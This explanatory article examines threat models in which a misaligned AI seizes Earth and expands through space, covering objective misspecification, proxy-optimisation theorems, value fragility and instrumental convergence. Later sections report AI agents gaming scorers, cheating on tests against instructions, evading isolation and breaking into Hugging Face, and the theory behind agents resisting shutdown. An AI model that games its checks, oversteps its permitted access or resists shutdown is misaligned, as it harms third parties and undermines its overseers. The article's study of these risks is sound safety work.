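# How far the harm from a misaligned AI could spread: interplanetary and galactic scenarios

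## What the scenario claims, and the terms it needs

Interplanetary and galactic misalignment scenarios are threat models in AI safety, the field that studies how AI systems could cause serious harm and how to prevent it. In each, a powerful AI system pursues a wrong or slightly wrong objective, gains control of Earth's resources and spreads into space, so that the harm reaches other planets, stars or galaxies. Suppose a company builds a system to increase the supply of electricity and scores it by the power it generates. The system becomes far more capable than its makers, takes over the mines and factories it needs, and defeats every attempt to switch it off. It covers the land with power plants, leaving no room for farms, and people soon die out. It then sends machines to Mercury and the asteroids, where they build copies of themselves out of local rock and eventually surround the Sun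 with a swarm of collectors. Probes with the same objective leave for the nearest stars and do the same there. After a million years, the machines generate an enormous amount of power, and the people who might have lived in that part of the galaxy never exist.

The story rests on a chain of five claims:

1. A powerful AI system has a wrong objective.
2. The system gains control on Earth.
3. It expands into space.
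4. Its goals stay fixed as it spreads.
5. Beings elsewhere, or beings who would otherwise have lived, are worse off.

The full scenario needs all five, but the outcome can still be harmful if one fails. A system that takes over Earth and never leaves has still ended human control of the future. If its distant copies develop different goals, they still spread through the galaxy, but without a single shared objective. If the space it fills was empty and would have stayed empty, the harm is limited to Earth.

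Each later section tests one or more of these links. No existing AI system has taken over a planet or spread beyond one, so most of the evidence is indirect and comes from theory about goals and power, engineering calculations about spacecraft, and astronomy. The claim about control on Earth has entered ordinary policy debate more than the others. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) counts loss of control among three dangers of a race between the United States and China, along with falling behind a rival and setting off a war. Its argument, which does not depend on space travel, is that a state that reached superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) first might dominate all the others, and that if the system escaped its makers' control, it might take that dominant position itself.

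### Misalignment, catastrophe and suffering

A misaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would not endorse. It need not be malicious or conscious. If a small group builds an AI to rule everyone else and it does what they want, it is not misaligned under this definition, even if everyone else is harmed.

An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys humanity's long-term potential, by extinction or by permanent loss of control. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), described existential risks as those that would annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A spreading AI fits only the second half of that description, because the AI is itself an intelligence that came from Earth, and it survives. It would also take the rest of the galaxy, which an asteroid that killed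 everyone would leave untouched and open to any species that came along later.

An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering far greater than all that has occurred on Earth so far. *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, by ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish, uses essentially this wording. *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on such risks, instead refers to suffering in "cosmically significant amounts", meaning amounts that are significant relative to the whole long-term future. Suffering on one planet could, over enough centuries, exceed all of Earth's past suffering and so meet the first definition, but it would not meet the second if it were a small part of a future with billions of inhabited worlds.

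ignoranceprior and colleagues class s-risks as a kind of existential risk, since a future full of misery also curtails what Earth's intelligent life could have become. Extinction and mass suffering can come apart, though. An AI that killed everyone and filled the galaxy with unfeeling machinery would cause an existential catastrophe and perhaps very little further suffering. People, for their part, could survive, settle the stars and create vast suffering on the way, and Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) treats settlement by humans and settlement by misaligned AI as possible routes to the same result. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, considers astronomical suffering, extinction and the absence of positive value together but as distinct problems, partly because a measure against one of them may make another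 more likely.

Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter greatly in deciding what to do now. Center on Long-Term Risk splits it into a moral claim, that future beings count and may be the large majority of all who ever live, and a factual claim, that people today can predictably do them some good. The factual claim is easier to doubt, because nobody knows what most present actions will lead to over a million years, a problem philosophers call cluelessness. The usual answer appeals to lock-in, a state in which one set of goals controls the future and nobody can change it any more. If an AI system could bring about lock-in within decades, a person who wants to affect the far future would need to foresee only those decades. That answer depends heavily on the claim that the goals would stay fixed. Longtermism addresses only how much weight the possibility of an AI spreading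 should have today, not whether an AI would spread.

### Three ways to get an objective wrong

The phrase "miscalibrated value function" can mean several things. Take "value function" for the moment as the ranking of outcomes that a system acts on, and write it as a weighted sum:

V(x) = w₁v₁(x) + w₂v₂(x) + … + wₙvₙ(x)

Here x is an outcome, each v measures how much of some good the outcome contains, and each w is the weight on that good. Human values are surely too complex for this formula, but it is enough to distinguish the errors. With a wrong weight, the system still promotes the good but gives it too much or too little priority. With a missing term, the weight is zero and the system is indifferent to the good. With a reversed sign, the weight is negative where it should be positive, and the system works against the good.

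For example, a system might divide 100 units of resources between two goods that people value equally, each with diminishing returns (v is the logarithm of the units spent on it). With the correct weights, the system spends 50 units on each. If the second weight is a tenth of its proper size, the split is about 91 to 9. If it is zero, the second good gets nothing. If it is negative, the system drives the second good as low as it can and would spend resources to lower it further. The assumption of diminishing returns matters because if every unit counted the same, a system with weights of 51 and 49 would spend all 100 units on the first good, and a slight misweighting would have the same result as a missing term.

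In most of the standard examples, the AI's objective is missing a term for something people care about. LessWrong's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly Paperclip Maximizer)* points out that an AI whose only aim was to eliminate cancer could succeed by killing every human, because that aim doesn't include keeping the patients alive. The same entry describes a system that maximises smiles as a proxy objective for happiness, meaning something measurable that a system optimises in place of what people want. This system might rebuild human faces or fill the galaxy with tiny smiling ones, an image the entry takes from the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

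In these cases people die or lose their future as a side effect. If a sign in the AI's objective is reversed, the AI aims to cause the harm, which is why that error matters most in discussions of s-risk. The error need not affect the whole objective. A near miss is an attempt at alignment that gets most of human values right and one crucial part wrong, and one weight with its sign reversed among many correct ones would be an example.

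### Forecasts, utilities and what people value

Engineers use "value function" in a narrower sense. In reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does, the value function is the system's estimate of the reward still to come:

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

Here s is the present situation, the r's are the rewards at each later step, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. E is the expected value, given how the system chooses its actions. For example, suppose a chess program gets a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, with no discount. If its estimated chance of winning from a certain position is seven in ten, that position has a value of 0.7. This value is a forecast, so further games can show that it is wrong, and training can correct it.

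In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to every outcome, and an agent with that function picks the action with the highest expected number. Unlike a value function's estimates, these numbers aren't predictions, so no observation can prove them false. A chess program with a badly calibrated value function plays badly, but an agent with the wrong utility function can still be extremely good at bringing about the outcomes it ranks highest. The interplanetary scenario concerns this second kind of error. From here on, "value function" means the ranking a system acts on, unless the context is reinforcement learning.

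What people value is harder to pin down than either. People disagree, change their minds and seldom rank outcomes consistently. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, notes that there is often no obvious way to identify a person's top goal, and that people might not have one. So "the correct weights" in the formula above are partly a fiction. The electricity system's values are still wrong, since hardly anyone would rank a planet of generators above a planet of people, but the vagueness makes "slightly wrong" difficult to measure.

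### Where the scenario comes from

Bostrom published two of the founding texts in the same year. One of them, *Astronomical Waste*, starts from the observation that stars give off energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support people. On his most cautious figures, each second of delay in settling the local supercluster of galaxies loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Bostrom concludes that, for anyone who wants to maximise total well-being, raising the probability that settlement ever happens matters far more than speeding it up, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect lasts years or decades. By his reckoning, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

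The argument does not cover misaligned AI, and a misaligned AI that spreads fits it oddly, because colonisation happens but the good lives still fail to appear. Usage has shifted to include such cases. According to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*, writers who cite the phrase in support of longtermism now typically mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion rather than the loss from delay.

The AI part of the story comes from the paperclip thought experiment in Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. A well-meaning team of programmers makes a serious mistake in designing a superintelligence's goals, and it ends up with making paperclips as its top goal. It then converts "first all of earth and then increasing portions of space" into paperclip factories. Bostrom adds that such a system would resist any attempt to alter its goal, and elsewhere in the paper he lists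 self-reproducing interstellar probes among the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop. The paper thus contains four of the five claims: the wrong objective, control of Earth, expansion, and fixed goals. It does not, however, discuss inhabitants of other worlds. The example is an illustration in a paper that Bostrom calls a cartoonish sketch, and it supplies no evidence that a real system would behave this way. He still thought the overall risk would be lowest if people built superintelligence with great care and as soon as possible, since it could help against other dangers.

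Yudkowsky had mentioned paperclips on a mailing list some months before Bostrom presented the paper, and he has since said that he meant a different failure. In Bostrom's version, the programmers give the machine the wrong goal, which researchers now call a failure of outer alignment. According to LessWrong, Yudkowsky meant a failure of inner alignment, in which people specify one goal but the system's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to a human. Either failure would provide the scenario's first step.

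Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) developed the case at length. It popularised the term "cosmic endowment" for the matter and energy that a civilisation could use if it settled space. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary, gives an estimate that this would be enough for about 10⁵⁸ emulated human lives. The book also called the general form of the paperclip problem "infrastructure profusion", in which an AI turns most resources into infrastructure for its goal at humanity's expense. Even a modest goal might lead to this outcome. *Superintelligence 12*, from the same series, describes an agent that wants exactly ten paperclips and, after making them, keeps spending resources to become more certain that there are ten.

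### Distances and populations

Nothing travels faster than light, so light-travel time is the shortest possible delay for a probe, a warning or a correction.

| Region | Distance | Light-travel time, one way |
|---|---|---|
| Mars | about 55 to 400 million km | 3 to 22 minutes |
| Proxima Centauri, the nearest star after the Sun | 4.2 light-years | 4.2 years |
| The Milky Way, edge to edge | about 100,000 light-years | about 100,000 years |
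| Edge of the affectable universe | 16.5 billion light-years | light never quite arrives |

The affectable universe, in the last row, is the region that anything leaving Earth now, at up to the speed of light, could ever reach. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that it contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those that astronomers can observe today. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, light sent outwards now approaches the boundary without ever crossing it. Light could reach half of the galaxies inside within 30 billion years and 99 per cent within 100 billion. These figures assume the standard cosmological model, and Ord notes that the boundary may not exist if the acceleration does not continue.

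The human presence in space is tiny compared with these distances. Nobody lives permanently beyond Earth. Space Daily's *As of September 2026, humanity has two continuously crewed space stations* (2026) names China's Tiangong and the International Space Station, both in orbit around Earth. Who Is In Space, a website that keeps a running count, listed ten people aboard them in the second half of 2026. Their crews all return to Earth, and People's Daily Online's *Tiangong* (2026) reports that Tiangong had completed nine crew rotations since November 2022. The next people on the Moon will also be visitors. Clubic's *La prochaine empreinte de pas sur la Lune sera-t-elle chinoise ou américaine ?* gives early 2028 as the expected date for an American landing and reports that China aims to land before 2030.

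Any interplanetary population that a misaligned AI might harm would therefore have to consist of future human settlers, aliens or machine minds. There could be human settlers if people leave Earth before the AI takes control or escape afterwards. Nobody has found an alien species, and philosophers dispute whether machine minds can suffer. An AI system might create such minds itself as it spread, so there could be victims even in places where nothing had ever lived.

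## How an error in an objective grows with the system's power

A weak system with a slightly wrong objective does little harm. The scenario depends on the harm growing as the system gains power, and the usual reason for expecting this is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. As commonly worded, the law is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' exam results, teachers will spend more time on exam technique, and the results will become a worse measure of what the pupils know.

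Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms, some much milder than others. In a mild case, a score is the sum of true quality and luck, both normally distributed with the same spread. On average, only half of the top scorer's lead over a large group then comes from true quality. That half still grows with the lead, so stricter selection on the score keeps improving true quality.

The extremal form of the law is more worrying. A proxy may follow the goal closely in the situations people have seen, but a powerful optimiser can create situations outside that range. For instance, countries that generate more electricity per person tend to be better places to live, but nobody has observed a country that gave up all its farmland for power plants. The electricity system described earlier converts all the farmland because that produces the most electricity. A less powerful system would have stayed within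 the range where more electricity was good for people.

### A missing term and a wrong weight

The earlier example of 100 units divided between two equally valued goods can also show how the loss depends on the system's power. True value is V = ln x + ln y, and the best split, 50 and 50, gives 2 ln 50 ≈ 7.82. If a system with the wrong objective takes over the allocation, its power is the number of units it can move from one good to the other.

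| Objective | Units it can move | Split (x / y) | True value | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counts only x | 10 | 60 / 40 | 7.78 | 0.04 |
| Counts only x | 40 | 90 / 10 | 6.80 | 1.02 |
| Counts only x | 49.9 | 99.9 / 0.1 | 2.30 | 5.52 |
| Counts only x | 49.999 | 99.999 / 0.001 | −2.30 | 10.13 |
| Weights x and y 60/40 | all | 60 / 40 | 7.78 | 0.04 |

The losses are easier to understand as budget cuts. A loss of 0.04 is what people would suffer if they lost 2 of the 100 units and divided the rest equally. A loss of 5.52 is equivalent to having only about 6 units to divide equally. Each time the remaining y shrinks to a tenth of its previous value, V falls by roughly another 2.30, so the loss has no upper limit.

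The system in the bottom row can move every unit, but it stops at 60 and 40 because going further would lower its own score. For a total budget of B units, its loss is

2 ln(B/2) − ln(0.6B) − ln(0.4B) = ln(0.25/0.24) ≈ 0.04

B cancels out, so the loss from a wrong weight would be the same if the system controlled a galaxy. A missing term is therefore ruinous at scale, but a wrong weight need not be, even if it is very small. With a weight of 0.001 on y, the system allocates only 0.1 units to y from a budget of 100, but that allocation grows with the budget, and at 50,000 units y is back to 50.

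### The general theorem

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a more general result about missing terms. In their model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. A constraint, C(s) ≤ 0, limits which states s are physically possible, and because every attribute uses up resources, they can't all increase without limit. The person's utility U depends on all L attributes, but the person can describe only J < L of them to a robot. The robot then changes the world step by step to raise a proxy utility that depends only on those J attributes, until the proxy is as high as the constraint allows.

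Their example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but well-being is extremely hard to measure, so they score the system on revenue and engagement. As the system optimises, true utility rises for a while, levels off and then falls below where it started. The same thing happens whichever two attributes they score it on.

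If the robot's changes settle at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little more, use the freed resources to increase something in the proxy, and score higher. This may not be a disaster, since the lowest possible level could be tolerable.

The main theorem gives a condition under which optimising an incomplete proxy is disastrous. For any level of utility u, consider the set of possible states with utility of at least u. The condition is that this set is compact for every u, which here mainly means that every attribute stays within finite bounds. Loosely, changing the world too much in any direction must be either impossible or bad. If the condition holds and the omitted attributes can fall far enough, optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below u, however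 low u is. If the set is not compact for some u, there is an incomplete proxy that a robot could maximise while utility keeps returning to u or higher.

A more intuitive condition uses what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call sensitivity, (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ), which is the utility gained from a little more of attribute i divided by the resources it takes. The theorem applies if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as that attribute grows, and if U and C meet some technical requirements on their shapes. Sensitivity can fall because each further increase in an attribute adds less utility or because it takes more resources. In the recommender example, utility is a plain sum of the four attributes, so sensitivity falls only because further increases take more resources.

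If both value and cost are linear, the argument fails. With V = x + y and a budget of 100, every split is worth 100, so a system that maximizes only x does no harm. With V = x + 10y, the same system achieves 100 out of a possible 1,000, a loss of 90 per cent that is the same at any budget. A system that rated x very slightly above y would do exactly the same damage, as in the earlier case of weights of 51 and 49. So the contrast between missing terms and wrong weights depends on diminishing returns. Bostrom counts potential lives one by one in his argument about astronomical waste, and anyone who accepts that way of counting should worry about wrong weights as well.

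The theorem also assumes that the worst possible states are very bad. In a report published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, a referee of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) interprets the theorem to mean, roughly, that an optimal agent performs arbitrarily badly if some region of possible states is arbitrarily bad. According to the meta-review, the referees' concerns included doubts about how far the results apply to real settings. The model also requires the proxy to keep rising as its attributes increase, which excludes goals that a system could fully satisfy.

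An objective may leave something out because its makers don't care about it. Grace (2020), in *Misalignment and misuse*, thinks it likely that people will build AI that gives them things they want at the expense of future or distant resources that they do not care about or do not own. If a system spreads into space, nearly everything it affects is distant in this sense.

### What could stop the loss

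One of the two remedies Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is a robot that holds constant every attribute the proxy leaves out, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. This works perfectly in the model, but in practice the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown list of things.

The other remedy is to let the person stop the robot or give it a new proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees nothing by itself, since a wasteful robot could destroy a huge amount of some omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, and the person's safest choice would be to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person can put the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the proxy and change the list as the world changes. Each step then leaves the person better off, as long as the steps are small. Combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state if the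 proxy at each step contains only the most and least sensitive attributes and the robot holds all the others constant.

The interactive method works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and leaves them able to change its objective. Both conditions become harder to meet as the light delay grows.

### Objectives learned from data

Few developers now write an objective as a list of attributes. Most train a system on examples of what people prefer, and it isn't obvious that the resulting objective has missing terms. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) covers this case by considering any fixed objective that scores outcomes, however its makers arrived at it. The paper calls a result catastrophic if its value falls below a safety threshold that is no higher than the value of doing nothing useful. In the paper's model,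 catastrophe comes from the system's competence. A robot with an untrained, random controller falls over and lies there, while a superintelligent robot that maximises a random objective rearranges the world to suit that objective.

One of their examples is a coding agent that runs an electricity grid and gets a higher score for fewer outages and for passing safety simulations. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, and then it alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The operator could rule out that trick after seeing it, but there are too many possible tricks to list in advance. Their theorem turns this into a lower bound on the information that a safe objective must contain:

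I ≥ (1/p) × D(v ‖ q)

I is the amount of information that the objective carries about what people really want, and v is the lowest acceptable value. Roughly, q is the value that a capable agent would produce by maximising a random objective, and p is the chance that any particular outcome is achievable. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probabilities differ. As p or q approaches zero, the bound goes to infinity.

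The bound depends heavily on its inputs. With v = 0.5, q = 0.01 and p equal to one in a million, it is about 2.3 million bits, or less than 300 kilobytes, far less than the data developers already use. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive figure by supposing that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that a safe objective would have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. In effect, they assume that acceptable outcomes are an extraordinarily small fraction of all possible ones, but nobody has measured that fraction.

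The main version of the theorem also assumes that knowing the value of one outcome gives no information about the value of any other. People's values do generalise, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike the next. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to clusters of similar outcomes and argue that the bound would remain very large, but they leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to later work. They also prove that a system with limited capability can improve on the starting point even when its objective contains very little information. In this result, as in the 10-unit case in the table, the danger depends on the system's power as much as on the error in its objective.

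### Whether human value is fragile

How much harm comes from leaving a value out of an AI's objective depends on what a good future needs. In his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argues that a future without detailed and reliable inheritance from human morals would contain "almost nothing of worth". Each of his examples removes one thing from an otherwise complete set of values. A mind with everything except boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings of discovery and friendship, but not real discoveries or friends, would produce only the feelings. A mind that placed no value on conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody to enjoy them, although Yudkowsky was unsure whether such a mind is possible. He thinks there is more than one value whose loss alone would be fatal, but not that this is true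 of every value.

This treats value as more like a product than a sum. If value is x times y, it is zero whenever either factor is zero. The worked example uses the logarithm of that product, ln x + ln y, so it assumes fragility and can't be evidence for it. If the formula were instead V = ln(1 + x) + ln(1 + y), losing y completely would reduce V from 7.86 to 4.62, a large but limited loss. Which formula is closer to the truth is an ethical question, and the answer probably differs from one good to another, since many people would regard a future without conscious beings as worthless but far fewer would say that of a future without music.

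Yudkowsky argues that most capable systems would explore only as long as exploring was useful and then repeat the best option they had found, whereas people still want novelty after that point. He is answering the objection that any capable mind would need something like boredom, because a system that only repeats itself never finds better methods.

A stronger reply is that developers now train language models on an enormous amount of human writing, which covers boredom, friendship and conscious experience at length. A system trained this way might acquire values broad enough that its remaining errors are mostly in how much weight it gives each one, and the 60/40 case suggests people could live with such errors. Such a system would also generalise in the way that the main theorem of Marklund and colleagues rules out.

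This reply has two problems. Training checks a system's values only in situations that come up in training, while the extremal form of Goodhart's law concerns situations that don't. A system can also know in detail what people value without acting on it. The reply has not persuaded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) states that superintelligent AI is very likely to pursue the wrong goals, and that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build it with anything like current methods.

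### Whether slight concern would be enough

Some writers think a system with badly wrong values would still keep people alive if it cared about them a little, because doing so would take such a small share of its resources. Earth receives about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. A system with the resources of a galaxy could leave that light alone with almost no effect on its total.

In the worked example, a system that values goods logarithmically gives each one a share of its budget equal to that good's weight. If the weight on people were one in a million and the system controlled a galaxy of 100 billion stars, people would receive the resources of 100,000 stars. If the system valued goods linearly, people would receive nothing, because every star would do more for the system's main goal. If its main goal were linear and its concern for people logarithmic, people would receive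 the same amount however far the system expanded, and that amount might or might not be enough to live on.

The argument is weakest while the system controls only part of Earth. The land and energy that people use are then a large share of everything available, so sparing people would mean giving up much of what the system could use, and people might still be able to switch it off. Resources from the rest of the galaxy would arrive too late to protect them. The system's concern might also be for something that only resembles human welfare, such as keeping a small population alive in conditions that nobody would choose. Even if everything went well, people would survive on a share that the system allotted to them. This would still be an existential catastrophe under the definition used here, because they would have permanently lost control of nearly all of the future.

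### Evidence from trained systems

*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) cites a database of more than 70 examples of proxy-seeking. In one, OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for hitting targets along the course, and the agent circled through the same targets without finishing the race. A healthcare system that used predicted costs as a proxy for illness rated Black patients as less sick than equally ill White patients, because hospitals and insurers had spent less on their care. Hadshar found the evidence for such behaviour strong, but none of the cases up to then had been catastrophic.

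A much larger case followed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on a hacking benchmark broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from the safety group Redwood Research. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack.

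Each agent had to break into a program by one permitted method, and for an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs that method could not work. Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to get a passing score. They soon worked out how to produce the right answers, but they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had got them, which it did not do in OpenAI's version of the test. The attack was mainly meant to find out how the scorer worked.

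METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway, which supports the point that knowing what people want is different from acting on it. But some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest, which doesn't fit a simple picture of each agent maximising its own score. Regular correction works only if somebody notices the problem, and according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI was not aware that its agents were attacking Hugging Face.

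The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which are the questions that matter most for the scenario. The investigators also relied on an AI model to read most of the material, and it was a version of one of the models involved. In comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, readers on the forum LessWrong objected that OpenAI's right to redact the report compromised its independence, and some blamed the benchmark's many impossible tasks for encouraging cheating. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and dozens more that METR has documented across the major AI companies.

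Unlike the METR investigation, controlled experiments can isolate causes. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so that correct code always failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Of the agents working alone, 7 per cent cheated. In some teams, the instructions added that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In those teams, 33 per cent of agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Once agents had seen a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94 per cent cheated.

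Rejecting the cheats helped only partly. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them also cheated. Vaid also placed one cheating agent in each of 12 networks of 256 agents, without marking any work as accepted. The share of agents cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round afterwards to 30 per cent three rounds later, but reached only 12 per cent when honest agents posted warnings.

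The robot in the theorem pursues one fixed proxy whatever happens, but these agents changed their behavior in response to a sentence in the instructions or a label on a teammate's work. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was of the same kind. The results show that trained systems often pursue a measured target against explicit instructions, but not that they have lasting preferences about outcomes for the world as a whole, which a superhuman system would need to act as the scenario describes.

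There is less evidence on whether proxy-seeking gets worse as systems become more capable. Hadshar describes a 2022 study by Pan and colleagues in which more capable agents strayed further, sometimes very suddenly, from the intended goal when the stated goal was wrong. Vaid's comparison of models shows no such pattern. Seeing a single accepted cheat raised the cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent for the older GPT-4.1, but from 17 to 58 per cent for the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. Vaid could count the cheats because the right answers were known, but for work beyond human ability there may be no known answers to check against.

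## Why a misaligned system would, or would not, expand beyond Earth

A misaligned system could ruin Earth without ever leaving it. The main reason to expect it to leave is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue many of the same intermediate ones. Money, for example, is useful both for curing malaria and for winning yacht races. Similarly, more energy and material and better protection would help a system achieve almost any goal, and nearly all of the energy and material is beyond Earth.

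### Why most goals favour more resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, describes a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. It can't win games while unplugged, so it has reason to stop anyone from unplugging it. More computing power would improve its play, and money would pay for chess tutors, so it has reason to get both. It should also keep copies of itself in several places, because damage usually strikes one place at a time. Most resources are in space and whoever gets there first can keep others out, so it has reason to go early. Omohundro calls these tendencies drives. A system acts on them unless its goals explicitly oppose them, and nothing in this robot's goal counts against theft or murder.

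In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalizes the argument by defining an intermediate goal as convergent if achieving it would raise an agent's chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations. He pairs this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If that is right, even a highly intelligent system could have goals that resources would help it achieve.

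Bostrom argues that a system with mature technology would have reason to expand into space, because it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it wanted, including computers, defences and backup copies. Expansion would also use few of the resources it already had. Once a single self-replicating probe works, it can build the next ones from material it finds, so the system would need to supply little beyond the first launch. Expansion would then be worthwhile even if each new star were only slightly useful.

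He limits this conclusion to a superintelligence with no serious rivals. A system that lacked the technology might find that expansion took too many resources, and one that started late might find that others had already taken everything within reach. He also admits that nobody understands well how a superintelligence would behave if it suspected that others like it existed.

### A goal confined to one place

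Bostrom argues that limiting a system's goals to Earth would not keep it from expanding into space. It could use the resources of other stars to run computers that worked out better ways to arrange things on Earth, and to build stronger defences around the planet. Each further star would help less than the one before, but each would also take less effort to acquire, so the expansion might continue indefinitely.

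The physicist S. Jay Olson (2022), in *A causal limit to communication within an expanding cosmological civilization*, shows that it would eventually stop. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, probes that travel far enough arrive too late for any signal of theirs to get home. If probes move at a fraction v of the speed of light, the greatest distance R from which a new colony can still signal home satisfies

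R/v + R = 16.6 billion light-years

If probes travel a distance R at a fraction v of the speed of light, light could cover R/v in the same time, and a signal home must then cover R. The sum of these two distances can't exceed 16.6 billion light-years, Olson's figure for the distance to the edge of the affectable universe. For probes close to the speed of light, this limits R to 8.3 billion light-years, and seven eighths of the volume they could settle lies beyond that limit. For probes at 26 per cent of the speed of light, half the volume lies beyond their limit. Computers beyond the limit could never send an answer home. Defences there would also be pointless, because nothing that set out from there after the probes arrived could reach home to attack it.

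The remaining eighth would still hold about 2.5 billion galaxies, based on Ord's count of 20 billion in the affectable universe. For a system with short-term goals, the delay matters more than the limit. If its goals for Earth extend only through the next century, no star more than 50 light-years away can help, because the journey out and the signal back would take over 100 years. Olson adds that expansion could continue past the limit if each new colony had its own reason to settle the next galaxy.

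### What the formal results prove

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) turns the argument into a small mathematical model. In the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and an agent can spend resources in a region to change it or to extract more resources. If the agent is indifferent to what happens in one region, can extract more there than it spends, and could achieve more elsewhere with the surplus than without it, then every optimal plan takes resources from that region. The model can include space travel by treating some regions as ones the agent can't affect until it has spent the resources needed to reach them.

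Another theorem covers an agent that cares about the region. If the agent could lose at most 5 units of utility there, and resources taken from the region would gain it more than 5 elsewhere, every optimal plan still takes some of them. Slight concern for people would therefore protect them completely only if it outweighed everything the agent could gain from their part of the universe. The theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. In a worked example it takes nearly everything, but the example assumes the agent has an almost unlimited use for energy.

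The model also assumes an agent that always finds the best plan, which no real system could do, and it doesn't properly account for rival agents. It starts from a maximiser with a fixed goal, so it can't be used to estimate how likely anyone is to build one.

In *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), Alexander Turner and colleagues compare how many goals favour shutdown with how many favour staying on, instead of assuming a particular goal. In their example, an agent can shut down permanently or enter one of two rooms. If a set of rewards makes shutdown the best choice, swapping the reward for being off with the reward for a place in one of the rooms where the agent can stay makes entering that room the best choice. So for every arrangement of rewards that favours shutdown, at least one favours staying on. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022),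 Turner and Tadepalli raise the share that favours staying on from at least half to at least three quarters, because the agent can settle in four places and only one is shutdown. In a game with many more places to settle, such as Pac-Man, perhaps only one arrangement in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it is far from enough to predict a catastrophe. He notes that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. To predict a takeover, one would have to show that an AI wants power so much, and cares so little about everything else, that it would permanently disempower humanity to get it.

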